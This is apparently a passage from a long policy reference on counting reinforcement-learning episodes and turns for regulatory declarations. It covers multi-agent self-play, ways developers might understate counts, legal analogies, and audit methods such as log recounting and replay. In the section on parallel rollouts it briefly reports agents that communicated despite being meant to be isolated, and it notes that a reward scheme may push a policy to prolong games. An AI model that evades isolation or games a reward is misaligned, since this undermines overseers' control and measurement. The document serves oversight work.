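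Freezing the opponent lowers the declared number from 40 to 20, and the update uses only 20 of the 40 responses. But the reward still comes just as late. If the developer copies the weights just before the game and has the copy play one side, the players are as evenly matched as before and the game takes just as long. The main drawback for the developer is that each game yields half as much training text, so twice as many games are needed. The rule for delegated sub-agents does not prevent the lower count, because an opponent does not work for the policy.

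### Players who move in sequence or at once

Software for training several agents counts steps in different ways. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) introduced *PettingZoo*, a library that gives such environments a common interface, and compared it with two older designs. In one, used by the training library RLlib, all agents act at every step, so a player waiting in a board game has to submit a dummy action. The other, used by OpenSpiel, a library of board and card games, represents a game as a tree in which one player moves at a time and dice rolls are moves by an extra player called Nature.

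PettingZoo also has agents act one after another. If the rules require simultaneous actions, the software collects them and applies them at the end of the round. The environment can be an agent too, with its own step whenever the world updates.

The table compares the 40-move game with a constructed game of 20 rounds in which both players choose at once.

| How the software counts | 40 moves, players alternate | 20 rounds, players choose at once |
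|---|---|---|
| All agents act at every step | 40 steps (80 actions, half of them dummies) | 20 steps (40 actions) |
| One agent acts at a time | 40 steps | 40 steps |
| One agent at a time, and the environment also takes steps | 80 steps | 60 steps |
| The opponent is part of the environment | 20 steps | 20 steps |

Terry and colleagues proved that every game in PettingZoo's form has an equivalent in which all agents step together, and that every game of that second kind has an equivalent in PettingZoo's form. As with Thompson's game trees, there is no single correct number of steps. The wording for turns gives a more consistent count because it covers only text the policy generates, which excludes dummy actions supplied by the harness. Under that wording, both games have 40 turns in self-play, whichever interface the developer uses. The longest chain of turns that must run one after another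 is 40 in the first game and 20 in the second.

Agents that act in the same step can still affect each other. Terry and colleagues describe a bug that nobody noticed for years in an open-source version of Cleanup. In this game, agents clear waste from a river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile. The software handled the agents in a fixed order, so the first agent could clear a tile and let the second agent's beam reach further within the same step. An inspector who applies the two-part test therefore has to know the order in which the software carried out "simultaneous" actions.

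### How SPIRAL turns games into training data

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation over resources. One model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is. At each turn the model reads the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives a move, and the harness updates the game.

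The only reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The discount factor is 1, so the first move gets as much credit as the last. For each role p in each game, the software keeps a running average of past rewards, b, and subtracts it:

A_p = R_p − b_p

In tic-tac-toe, moving first helps. If the first player's average reward is 0.2, the second player's is −0.2, and a win for the first player gives its turns an advantage of 0.8 and the second player's turns −0.8. The two players' figures are always equal and opposite, which is another sign that the game has a single result.

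Developers still have a good reason to keep separate averages. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%.

The games also grew much longer during training. The last column below is an estimate that multiplies the two averages before it.

| Training step | Moves per game | Reasoning tokens per move | Reasoning tokens per game |
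|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 4,061 | 6,900 |
| 128 | 7.63 | 1,609 | 12,300 |
| 256 | 8.47 | 1,755 | 14,900 |
| 400 | 9.55 | 2,032 | 19,400 |

At first the average game ended in under two moves, presumably because the untrained model often made illegal ones. By the end of training, games had more than five times as many moves but less than three times as many tokens. A declaration based on the first few updates would have been far too low, as with LEAD-RL.

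A developer could also avoid mentioning games. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin et al., 2026), which builds on SPIRAL, describes its data as 400 updates of 128 samples each, or 51,200 "game transitions". If a transition is one player's response, the developer could declare 51,200 episodes of one turn. If each game counted as an episode instead, and games were as long as SPIRAL's final ones, the same data would be about 5,400 episodes of 9.5 turns.

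Training on all three of SPIRAL's short games raised a small model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%.

Liu and colleagues also tried opponents that never changed. When the model trained only on poker, self-play raised the average to 43.4%, but playing against a fixed Gemini model left it at 33.4%, slightly below where it started. The model learned to beat Gemini, winning 62.5% of games late in training, but its reasoning didn't improve. So a developer who freezes an opponent for a whole run to report a lower number may end up with a worse model. To avoid this, the developer could refresh the frozen opponent after every update, as with frozen sub-agents, and still report half the count.

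Feng and colleagues changed the reward as well. They had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game and used

A = A_game × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where φ, from 0 to 1, measures how well the reasoning would apply outside the game, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it develops from turn to turn. Both players can now gain from the same game. The grading instructions set ψ to 0 when there are only one or two turns, so a policy can earn this extra credit only in longer games, which might encourage it to prolong them. An inspector would need those instructions to understand why the turn count was rising.

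The method scored 76% on a set of mathematics problems, against 71% for SPIRAL, and 20% against 10% on the 2024 AIME competition, a difference of three problems out of 30. The SPIRAL scores come from a rerun by Feng and colleagues. Liu and colleagues had reported 78.2% and 19.7% for SPIRAL on the same tests, so much of the improvement may come from differences in set-up.

### Different lengths in OpenAI Five

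In SPIRAL, the whole game determines the credit, and the discount doesn't shorten that span. In the older system OpenAI Five, a game, a piece of training data and the discount covered very different lengths of play. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it trained against itself in 80% of its games and against older versions in the rest. The policy acted on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute game had about 20,000 steps.

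At first the developers waited for each game to finish before training on it. Games could take two hours to run, and by then the weights had changed so much that the data was often useless or harmful. They switched to sending a fragment of the game every 256 steps, which the training software divided into samples of 16 steps.

Berner and colleagues describe the discount by its horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

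T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. The horizon was raised from 60 to 840 seconds over the run. A reward's weight halves after about 69% of the horizon, which gives the half-lives in the table.

| Length | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 16 | 2.1 seconds |
| Rollout fragment | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Half-life of the discount at the start | 312 | 42 seconds |
| Half-life of the discount at the end | 4,370 | 9.7 minutes |
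| Game | 20,000 | 45 minutes |

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), which studies the trained model, notes that it could play hour-long games although training traced errors back through only 16 steps. This worked because the critic's estimate at the end of each fragment stood in for the rest of the game, so over many updates credit for distant rewards passed back from one fragment to the next. A reward 20,000 steps ahead counted at about 4% of its value at the final setting, up from practically nothing at the first.

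Under the wording for episodes, the whole game is one episode. A developer who declared the training sample as the episode would report a length 1,250 times too small. The half-life is also worth declaring for each stage of the run, because it affected what the policy learned. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, up to 12 minutes, the longest horizon they tried.

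Ten heroes act in each step of game time, and a separate copy of the policy controls each hero, so a self-play game of about 20,000 steps contains about 200,000 decisions. When the policy in training plays against an older version, it makes only about 100,000 of those decisions.

### Teams that share a reward

The five heroes on a team also shared some of their rewards. If hero i earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero's reward became

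rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Berner and colleagues called τ "team spirit" and raised it from 0.3 to 1. If one hero earns a reward of 1 and its teammates earn nothing, a τ of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06, while a τ of 1 gives all five 0.2. These figures leave out the opposing team's average, which the software also subtracted. All five heroes belong to one episode because, at either setting, a hero's action can influence a reward that a teammate earns later, and part of that reward enters the hero's own advantage.

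In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in teams of four with no leader, roles or turn order. Each agent worked on its own copy of a task, such as finding the exit from a maze of rooms, and could message the others. The team succeeded if any member found the answer. For each problem, the software compared eight teams and assigned each team's advantage to every token its members produced.

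This makes 32 transcripts but only eight episodes. A developer who trained 32 agents separately on the same problem would have 32 episodes, so the number of transcripts on a form could not distinguish the two runs. The rule for sub-agents does not cover these teams either, because the harness starts all four agents at the beginning and none of them starts another.

The agents' turn counts depend partly on timing. When a message arrives for an agent that is generating text, the harness waits for the current model call to finish, which can generate at most 1,024 tokens, and then inserts a notice that ends a turn. If a teammate's message arrives later, the agent may already have finished, so repeating the run on faster or slower machines could change the count. An inspector therefore has to take the count from the stored record of the original run.

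A team's size in training is a poor guide to its size in use. Jha and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, twice as many as in training, and these teams solved over 25 times as many information-sharing problems as the strongest alternative tested.

### Agents that come and go

A persistent world may have no last move, and its agents may arrive or leave at any time. Suppose a simulated town runs for a year, and the policy plays its shopkeepers, each of whom stays for a week. An agent's stay is a reasonable episode if its reward stops when it leaves. If its advantage also includes the shop's profits under the next owner, the episode continues through the successor's stay. Otherwise, a developer could replace the shopkeeper every hour and report one-hour episodes, even though training rewards the shop's results over the whole year.

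Some agents leave a game only temporarily. A hero who dies in Dota 2 returns after a delay, so a developer who ended an agent's episode at each death would split one game into many episodes.

Agents that stay only briefly lower the average count, just as one-step sub-agents do, so the developer should also declare the highest count.

### Leagues that rank agents over many games

In DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, several agents trained together in a league and learned to beat particular groups of other agents. A developer could also rank the agents in a league and copy the best ones, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested. Suppose the ranking uses each agent's results in 500 games of 40 moves each, played one after another.

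The clause on selection treats all 500 results as used in the advantage of every move since the last ranking. But the first part of the test still applies, so games 3 and 400 belong to the same episode only if a move in game 3 can influence game 400. If every game starts afresh against opponents that never change, it can't, so an episode is still 40 turns long.

If the opponents learn between games, it can. An agent could play badly against a rival until the rival picked up bad habits, then exploit them in the games that remained. The episode would then be up to 20,000 turns long. (Ordinary self-play also trains the policy's future opponent, but ordinary weight updates do not merge episodes, so each game remains separate.)

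A ranking only weakly influences any single move, so the developer should report the number of games the ranking is based on alongside the figure of 20,000 turns.

### When parallel rollouts are not isolated

Developers usually assume that parallel rollouts cannot affect each other. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an evaluation had communicated with each other, although they were supposed to be isolated. A developer's plan to keep rollouts apart is therefore not enough evidence to count them as separate.

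The same failure in training could change the number of episodes. Under GRPO, eight attempts at one task are eight episodes only if none can change another's score. Suppose a message from one attempt lets another succeed. The group's average reward rises by 0.125, and the sender's advantage falls by the same amount. Both parts of the test now hold, so eight attempts of 20 turns become one episode of 160 turns. Training would reinforce using such messages and slightly discourage sending them.

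Perfect isolation is probably unrealistic to require, because agents that share a server can delay each other, as Jha and colleagues found when long generations held up teammates. A delay matters for the count only if it can change what another agent reads or its training score, for example by making it miss a time limit.

### A counting rule for several agents

The wording below extends the rules for episodes and sub-agents and does not come from a published source:

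Model instances belong to the same group if, during a rollout, one can change what another reads or how training scores it. The group includes opponents, teammates and instances that join later, whether or not training updates their weights. Parallel rollouts count as separate groups only if the developer can show from its records that they did not influence each other in these ways. For each group, the developer declares the total turns and tool calls across all instances, the highest counts for any one instance, and the number of turns in the longest chain that must run in sequence. The developer measures episode length along that chain, regardless of which instances take the turns. Replacing an instance does not end an episode if a later reward is used to calculate the advantage of the instance that left. If the developer ranks instances over several games, it also declares the number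 of games.

| Example | Highest count for one agent | All agents together | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-move game in self-play | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| The same game with a frozen opponent | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 rounds in which both players choose at once | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| One game by OpenAI Five, in steps | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Eight attempts of 20 turns that exchange messages | 20 | 160 | 20 to 160 |

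Freezing the opponent no longer changes any of these numbers. The last row has a range because the chain depends on which attempts waited for messages from others.

A developer could still cut the chain from 40 turns to 20 by replacing the frozen opponent with an ordinary chess program, which is not a model instance. The time between the first move and the reward would change little if the program played at a similar speed, which is one reason to declare episode length in hours as well as turns. The joint count, by contrast, can overstate how far ahead training teaches agents to plan. In a town of 1,000 shopkeepers who take 1,000 turns each, it reaches a million even if training rewards each shopkeeper only for their own week, so a cap on planning should apply to episode length instead.

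## Writing rules against splitting, merging and relabelling

Swapping a frozen opponent for a chess program is one of many ways to lower a count while training goes on rewarding much the same thing. The moves in the earlier sections fall into five kinds (the sorting does not come from a published source):

- Splitting breaks one long episode or rollout into several short ones.
- Merging packs several turns or calls into one.
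- Moving shifts work to something the definition leaves out, such as a frozen sub-agent.
- Renaming changes a label or a boundary in the log and nothing else.
- Choosing a flattering statistic means reporting whichever average, sample or stage of the run gives the lowest number.

Bank customers, taxpayers and nuclear powers had reasons to split, merge or relabel their activities long before AI developers did. The rules written to stop them have a track record that includes mistakes.

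### How US banks add up cash

In 1972 the US Treasury began requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer with $18,000 could avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000. The government closed this gap about 15 years later by adding one rule for banks and one for their customers.

eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in, or more than $10,000 out, on one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. A deposit made at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). So the two $9,000 deposits lead to a report, whatever the customer's reasons.

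The rule for customers depends on those reasons. A section of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to split a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reports. It covers splits that the arithmetic misses, such as $9,000 at each of two banks. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

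Adding transactions up is hard in practice because the duty to do so depends on what the bank knows. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, a ruling from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, covers a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both.

*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that banks also read the rule differently. Some recorded who handed over the cash in every transaction, one did so starting at $500, and three large banks only recorded this for transactions of $10,000 or more. One large bank described combined reports with more than 750 parties. Investigators complained that combining unrelated people in a report makes it harder to trace the money. In 2023, law enforcement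 agencies looked at fewer than 3% of the reports that banks and other institutions had filed over the previous decade.

The combined reports seem to pick up activity worth investigating. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) looks at investigations opened in fiscal year 2025 in which a main subject had a cash report. In 89.1% of them, at least one of those reports combined several transactions. That doesn't prove the reports helped, but many of the combined reports would not exist without the adding-up rule.

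The purpose rule caused a different problem. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined how the IRS had enforced the rule. In 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where auditors could determine the source of the money, the people and businesses involved had obtained it legally. The statute allows this because splitting is an offence even when the money was legally obtained, but it is hard to believe that Congress had mainly such people in mind.

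The threshold is also out of date. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, and that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. Treasury is now considering a higher threshold, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A cap on turns or tool calls would go out of date much faster, so whoever sets one should also set a date for revising it.

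### When tax courts treat several steps as one

US tax law deals with splitting through the step transaction doctrine, which judges developed case by case. Suppose a direct sale would be taxable, but a taxpayer reaches the same result in two steps that are not taxable separately. A court may treat the two steps as one sale and tax it. Courts have used three tests to decide when steps belong together:

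- Under the binding commitment test, the taxpayer must already have been obliged to take the later steps when taking the first. The Supreme Court required this in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968).
- Under the interdependence test, the steps count as one if the early ones would have been pointless without the rest.
- Under the end result test, they count as one if the taxpayer intended them from the start as parts of a single plan. The Court of Claims applied this test in *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969).

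Courts can disagree about the same facts. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner*, the owners of a group of franchises merged them into McDonald's in return for shares, then sold the shares about six months later. The Tax Court treated the merger and the sale as separate, but in 1982 an appeals court reversed the decision and treated them as one. McDonald's wanted the steps combined because this increased its deductions. A developer could likewise ask to combine rollouts whenever that produced a better-looking figure.

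Suppose a policy completes a 200-turn project in ten rollouts of 20 turns, each starting from the files the previous one left. The table shows how many units each test would give for three constructed versions of this training run.

| Test | Harness starts each rollout, reward for the whole project | Employee starts each rollout, reward for the whole project | Employee starts each rollout, separate reward for each |
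|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Interdependence | 1 if a part-finished project is useless | 1 if a part-finished project is useless | 1 if a part-finished project is useless |
| End result | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-part test for episodes | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The binding commitment test is easy to check in the harness code, but a developer can defeat it by paying someone to press a button. The end result test is hard to evade, but it depends on what the developer planned, and it merges the rollouts in the last column even though training never credited the early ones with later results. The two-part test is more useful for those rollouts if the concern is how far ahead training rewards planning. An inspector can also apply it by rerunning the advantage calculation, without asking what anyone intended.

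### One bomber, one warhead

Adding items up works only if the inspector can see them. The 2010 New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Under Article III, a missile counted as the number of warheads mounted on it, but a bomber counted as one warhead. A heavy bomber can carry as many as 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

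The official US explanation, in *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, is that neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. If inspectors had counted only what was on board, every bomber would have counted as zero. The weapons were stored on or near the bases. Kristensen (2010), a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, reported that the United States wanted to count them there but Russia refused to allow bunker inspections. Bombers are easy to count, even by satellite.

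The trade-off was a less accurate warhead count. Kristensen estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed warheads at the time and Russia about 2,600, but the rule would have counted only 1,650 and 1,740. The difference, about 1,310 warheads, was more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had combined.

Most of this error came from counting each bomber as one warhead. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), a research project on Russia's arsenal, pointed out that the two countries could have counted each bomber as ten warheads without extra inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the rule by arguing that the earlier START I treaty had also undercounted bomber weapons. According to the official analysis, the low count was deliberate, because bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

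Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States tried a more realistic count by counting the weapons stored at its bomber bases. But it then moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from the bases to central storage, where they no longer counted.

When records are missing, a declaration could use a fixed rate, which should be well above the typical number, unlike the one in New START. Suppose a developer's sub-agents run on another company's servers and typically take 30 turns each. Counting each sub-agent as one turn would give the developer a reason to send every sub-agent there, while counting each as 100 turns until the developer produces the record would give it a reason to get the record.

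### Which computation counts in the European Union

The closest precedent for AI developers is the European Commission's (2025) guidance on counting training compute, published in July 2025 as an annex to its guidelines on which general-purpose models the AI Act covers. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission thought it infeasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, so it used compute and the kinds of output a model can produce as criteria.

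The compute count is cumulative, so a provider gains nothing by dividing training into stages. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, along with the main training. A provider therefore can't lower the total by using one model to write training text for another and leaving out the compute used to write it.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, gets similar treatment. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the small model's total includes the compute that went into the large one. If the large model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the distillation took 10²² FLOP, the small model's total is 5.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

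If a model was trained to imitate another model's rollouts, its declaration should include the other model's figures. Otherwise, developers could use distillation to evade every count in this reference. For example, a developer could train one model on month-long episodes, have a second model imitate its rollouts, and declare that the second model had no reinforcement learning episodes.

The European approach has also had difficulties. The draft threshold for a general-purpose model was 10²² FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) recounts, and the Commission raised it tenfold in the final version. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk, but their providers can contest this. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. WilmerHale's summary confuses the size of a training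 run with the speed of a computer by describing the total as operations "per second".

It is too early to tell how well the counting rules will hold up in a dispute. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

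### Precise rules and purpose tests

A developer can turn a precise rule into a program that calculates the declared number, and an inspector who runs the same program on the same log will get the same answer. Nobody has to prove what anyone intended. But a developer can also see from the rule exactly where counting stops, such as at a second bank, a central storage site or a folder of saved web pages. The rule's drafters can usually close such a gap only after someone has used it.

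A standard based on purpose covers arrangements that nobody foresaw. Its vagueness may even help when it applies to a few large companies with good lawyers, because a company that is unsure what the standard prohibits will probably avoid borderline arrangements. But as bank customers and taxpayers have found, enforcement also affects people with nothing to hide, and two courts can disagree about the same facts.

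A developer's purpose is an especially poor test for judging training runs because nearly every change that lowers a count also has an engineering reason. Moving calls into scripts and summarizing a full context can both lower a count, and both improved agents in the tests described earlier. A developer accused of evasion could cite such results and say the change was made to improve the agent, which would often be true. To decide the case, a regulator would have to work out what the engineers would have built without the rule.

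A standard based on effects avoids that question. The wording below does not come from a published source:

If a change to the harness, the reward code or the division of tasks lowers a declared figure by more than half, the developer declares the figure with and without the change, measured on the same sample of tasks. If the change does not otherwise substantially affect the policy's training, the higher figure counts towards any limit.

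A developer who moved calls into scripts and got a much better agent would declare both figures, and the lower one would count. Cutting a project into ten rollouts while keeping the same rewards would gain a developer nothing. Disputes over the word "substantial" would be about measurements rather than motives. The comparison need not be large, since Mao and colleagues compared direct calls with scripts on only 240 tasks.

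Purpose still matters for punishment. US bank law separates counting from punishment well. The bank adds up the deposits without needing to know why the customer split them, and only a prosecutor has to prove a purpose. A training rule could do the same, so that a developer that misread a definition would correct its declaration, and one that set out to mislead would face a penalty. Combining a count that ignores purpose with a penalty that depends on it seems better than using either alone, mainly because an honest developer can then find out in advance what number to declare.

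### Average, maximum or full distribution

Even with a perfect definition of a turn, the developer has to summarize millions of turn counts, one for each rollout. Suppose a run contains a million rollouts, of which 990,000 take 10 turns each and 10,000 (1%) take 2,000 each. The developer then adds nine million easy questions that the policy answers in one turn each.

| Statistic | Original run | With nine million easy questions added |
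|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.9 turns | 3.9 turns |
| Median | 10 turns | 1 turn |
| 99th percentile | 10 turns | 10 turns |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,000 turns | 10 turns |
| Maximum | 2,000 turns | 2,000 turns |
| Share of all turns that belong to 2,000-turn rollouts | 67% | 51% |

(The 99th percentile is the smallest length that at least 99% of rollouts do not exceed.)

The median and the 99th percentile don't reflect the long rollouts, although two-thirds of the policy's turns happen in them. The 99.9th percentile reflects them in the original run, but not after the easy questions are added. A developer can defeat any fixed percentile by adding enough easy questions, and this takes little computing because each is answered in one turn.

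Padding cannot lower the maximum, but a single rollout stuck in a loop can raise it. The maximum can also be the same for a run with one long rollout as for a run with 10,000 long ones, and it may just equal the limit set in the harness.

The share of turns in long rollouts is the hardest figure to dilute. The developer would need about 370 million extra one-turn answers to bring it down to 5%. A regulator setting a cap could therefore use the maximum together with the share of turns in rollouts above some length.

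Asking for the whole distribution would be better still, and it takes little space. A form could group rollouts by number of turns, doubling the upper limit each time: 1, 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on. Twenty-one groups would cover rollouts of up to just over a million turns. For each group, the developer would give the number of rollouts and their total turns. A reader could then calculate the mean exactly and any percentile to within a factor of two.

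The rules must also prevent the developer from choosing which rollouts to include. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a small coding agent to repair software. In their ordinary training run, rollouts averaged 32,212 tokens overall, but successful ones averaged 24,592. A developer who reported "the average completed repair" would give a figure 24% lower than the average for all rollouts.

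The main method had 8,464 rollouts available for updating the policy. The policy also produced 6,280 preparation rollouts that never entered an update. Separate teacher models used these to write advice for the policy and to design new tools. A declaration should list both kinds on separate lines, since both shaped the final agent.

### Counts that drift during training

The same experiment shows how much a count can change within one run. Tang and colleagues trained the agent in two passes over the same 1,058 tasks. They measured how often the agent ran tests in each rollout during the first ten updates of each pass.

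| Training | Test runs per rollout, first pass | Test runs per rollout, second pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.87 | 1.58 | −45% |
| With written advice | 3.16 | 1.78 | −44% |
| With written advice and extra tools | 2.83 | 1.21 | −57% |

Tests are only some of an agent's tool calls, and each row comes from a single training run, so the cause of the decline is unclear. But the decline happened in all three runs, including the last, where the agent had testing tools and reminders to use them. A developer who measured only the second pass would report roughly half as many test runs as one who measured the first.

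The harness can also change partway through. In the main method, a teacher model detected that the policy was testing less and changed the tool that prepares a finished repair so that it ran the relevant tests automatically. Tests that the policy had once called separately now ran inside another call, so the number of tool calls could fall while testing increased, without anyone trying to hide anything.

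Counts can also rise during a run, as the length of SPIRAL's games did, so it isn't safe to measure only at the start or only at the end. The rule could divide every run into ten stages with equal numbers of updates and require a distribution of counts for each. It should fix the stage boundaries in advance, or developers could choose the ones that give the lowest figures.

Declared limits hide even large differences in the number of turns used. Tang and colleagues allowed at most 60 turns per rollout in all their training runs. The average was 52 turns in ordinary training, 48 with task-specific advice that explained a repair strategy without pointing to the code, and 34 with hints from a teacher model that nearly revealed the answer. With those hints, the policy no longer had to do some of the work itself, such as finding the faulty code, and the resulting agent did worse than the ordinary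 one once it had to work without them. They allowed 150 turns when testing the trained agents.

### How the candidate definitions compare

Each row in the table below is a complete form entry, with a unit and a statistic. "Holds" means the manipulation does not lower the figure, and "partly" means the manipulation lowers it in some cases. The ratings are judgements based on the cases in this reference and do not come from a published source.

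The last three rows use the wordings from earlier sections and include every model instance. Their counts are per episode rather than per rollout because a developer can end a rollout at any time, but can end an episode only by changing which rewards reach which outputs. "Full distribution" means the grouped figures described above, for each stage of the run.

No entry in the table works against every tactic. Developers can still lower the number of turns by batching commands. Merging affects tool-call counts less, except when a script does all its work inside the sandbox. Measuring episodes in hours as well as turns helps because batching reduces hours less than turns. Moving work is the hardest tactic to prevent, since a developer can always build more of the work into a tool or prepare it before the rollout begins.

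| Entry on the form | Splitting | Merging | Moving | Renaming | Flattering statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean user messages per logged episode | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Most model calls in any rollout | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Median tool requests in the main agent's transcript | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Largest context used, in tokens | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
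| Mean critical steps per rollout | Fails | Fails | Partly | Holds | Fails |
| Turns per episode, full distribution | Holds | Fails | Partly | Holds | Holds |
| Tool calls per episode, full distribution | Holds | Partly | Partly | Holds | Holds |
| Episode length in turns and hours, full distribution | Holds | Partly | Partly | Holds | Holds |

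## Checking declared counts against a run's records

A developer can put false numbers on even the best-designed form. An inspector can look for them with five checks, starting with those that need only files and ending with one that needs measurements of the chips. (The procedure does not come from a published source.)

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 32 billion active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token). The developer declares one million rollouts, each with 20 turns and 20,000 tokens. The declaration omits another 300,000 tokens per rollout that frozen sub-agents generated.

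### Reading the training code

The inspector first reads the code that assigns rewards, computes advantages and masks tokens. This requires access to the source files and to the settings for every stage of the run. Reading the code catches a false episode length, because the code determines which rewards enter which advantages. It can also reveal work that is missing from the form. In the example, the inspector would find a function that starts sub-agents and a mask that drops their text, and could then ask for the sub-agents' logs.

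*VeriGraph* (2026) trains a data analysis agent and masks out the whole rollout if the policy submits no answer within the turn limit or never makes a successful tool call. A developer who uses a similar mask might count only the rollouts that entered an update. This count would omit every rollout that ran out of turns, and those rollouts have the most turns.

The developer may hand over code that differs from the code that ran. The inspector can test for this by recomputing the advantages for some stored batches and comparing them with the logged values.

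### Recounting from the raw logs

Next, the inspector runs a counting program over the raw event logs described in the section on turns. This needs the complete logs but no special hardware. It catches arithmetic errors, selective samples and counts made under a different definition. The declared rollouts in the example contain 20 billion tokens, which take up about 80 gigabytes, so the inspector can recount all of them.

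The logs should also agree with the training settings. If each step uses 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts, 100 steps should produce 409,600 rollouts, and a log with fewer is incomplete. Deleting sub-agent logs would also leave a gap. If the developer in the example did this, the sub-agents' reports would still be in the main agent's context, as inserted text with no recorded source.

Some developers already keep much of the data needed for this check. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a replay record that contains the simulated world's starting seed, the versions of the tools and scoring program, every action and observation, file changes, and the reason the rollout ended. An inspector could count turns from such a record, but would also need the rewards and advantages to measure episodes. *Apodex 1.1* also describes separating infrastructure failures from the policy's failures before training,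 so the inspector should ask for the rollouts removed in this step.

### Replaying a random sample of rollouts

A log can be complete and consistent but still false. To test whether the policy generated the logged text, the inspector picks rollouts at random and runs them through the model again. This requires the harness settings, the model's weights from when each rollout was generated, and the random seed (the starting value for the random numbers that help choose each token).

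The inspector can feed the whole text to a trusted copy of the model in one pass, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) do in *DiFR*. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the text again one token at a time. At each position, the inspector checks which token the copy would have chosen with the same seed. Small rounding differences between chips prevent a perfect match, but over 98% of tokens agreed in the paper's tests. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

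Replay should also detect when a developer has cut turns out of a transcript. The policy generated its later tokens with the missing text in its context, so many of them would no longer match the replay. Karvonen and colleagues tested replay for detecting wrong settings and software bugs, so this use is an extrapolation.

If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

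1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that an inspector who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of detecting false entries if they make up 0.1% of the records. The size of the run barely affects this chance, but it falls to 27% if only 0.01% of the entries are false, such as 100 of a million rollouts.

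Checking more of the suspicious records can shorten an audit. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) audited the fine-tuning of language models by sampling more heavily from steps with unusual losses or weight changes. Compared with uniform sampling, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with wrong learning rates. The audit took 38% longer when the cheating was skipped updates, which did not look unusual. An inspector of rollouts could likewise favour those that took hours but contain few turns, while still drawing part of the sample from the whole run.

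Replay is harder when a training system updates the weights partway through a rollout. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a system that stops generating once it has enough finished rollouts and stores the unfinished ones until after the weight update. A rollout resumed after the update contains tokens from two versions of the policy, so to replay it the inspector needs both sets of weights and the point where they changed.

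Replay tests only the model's part of the record. A website the model used may have changed since the run, so the inspector normally has to use the stored tool results, which the developer could have altered.

### Comparing with sandbox and network records

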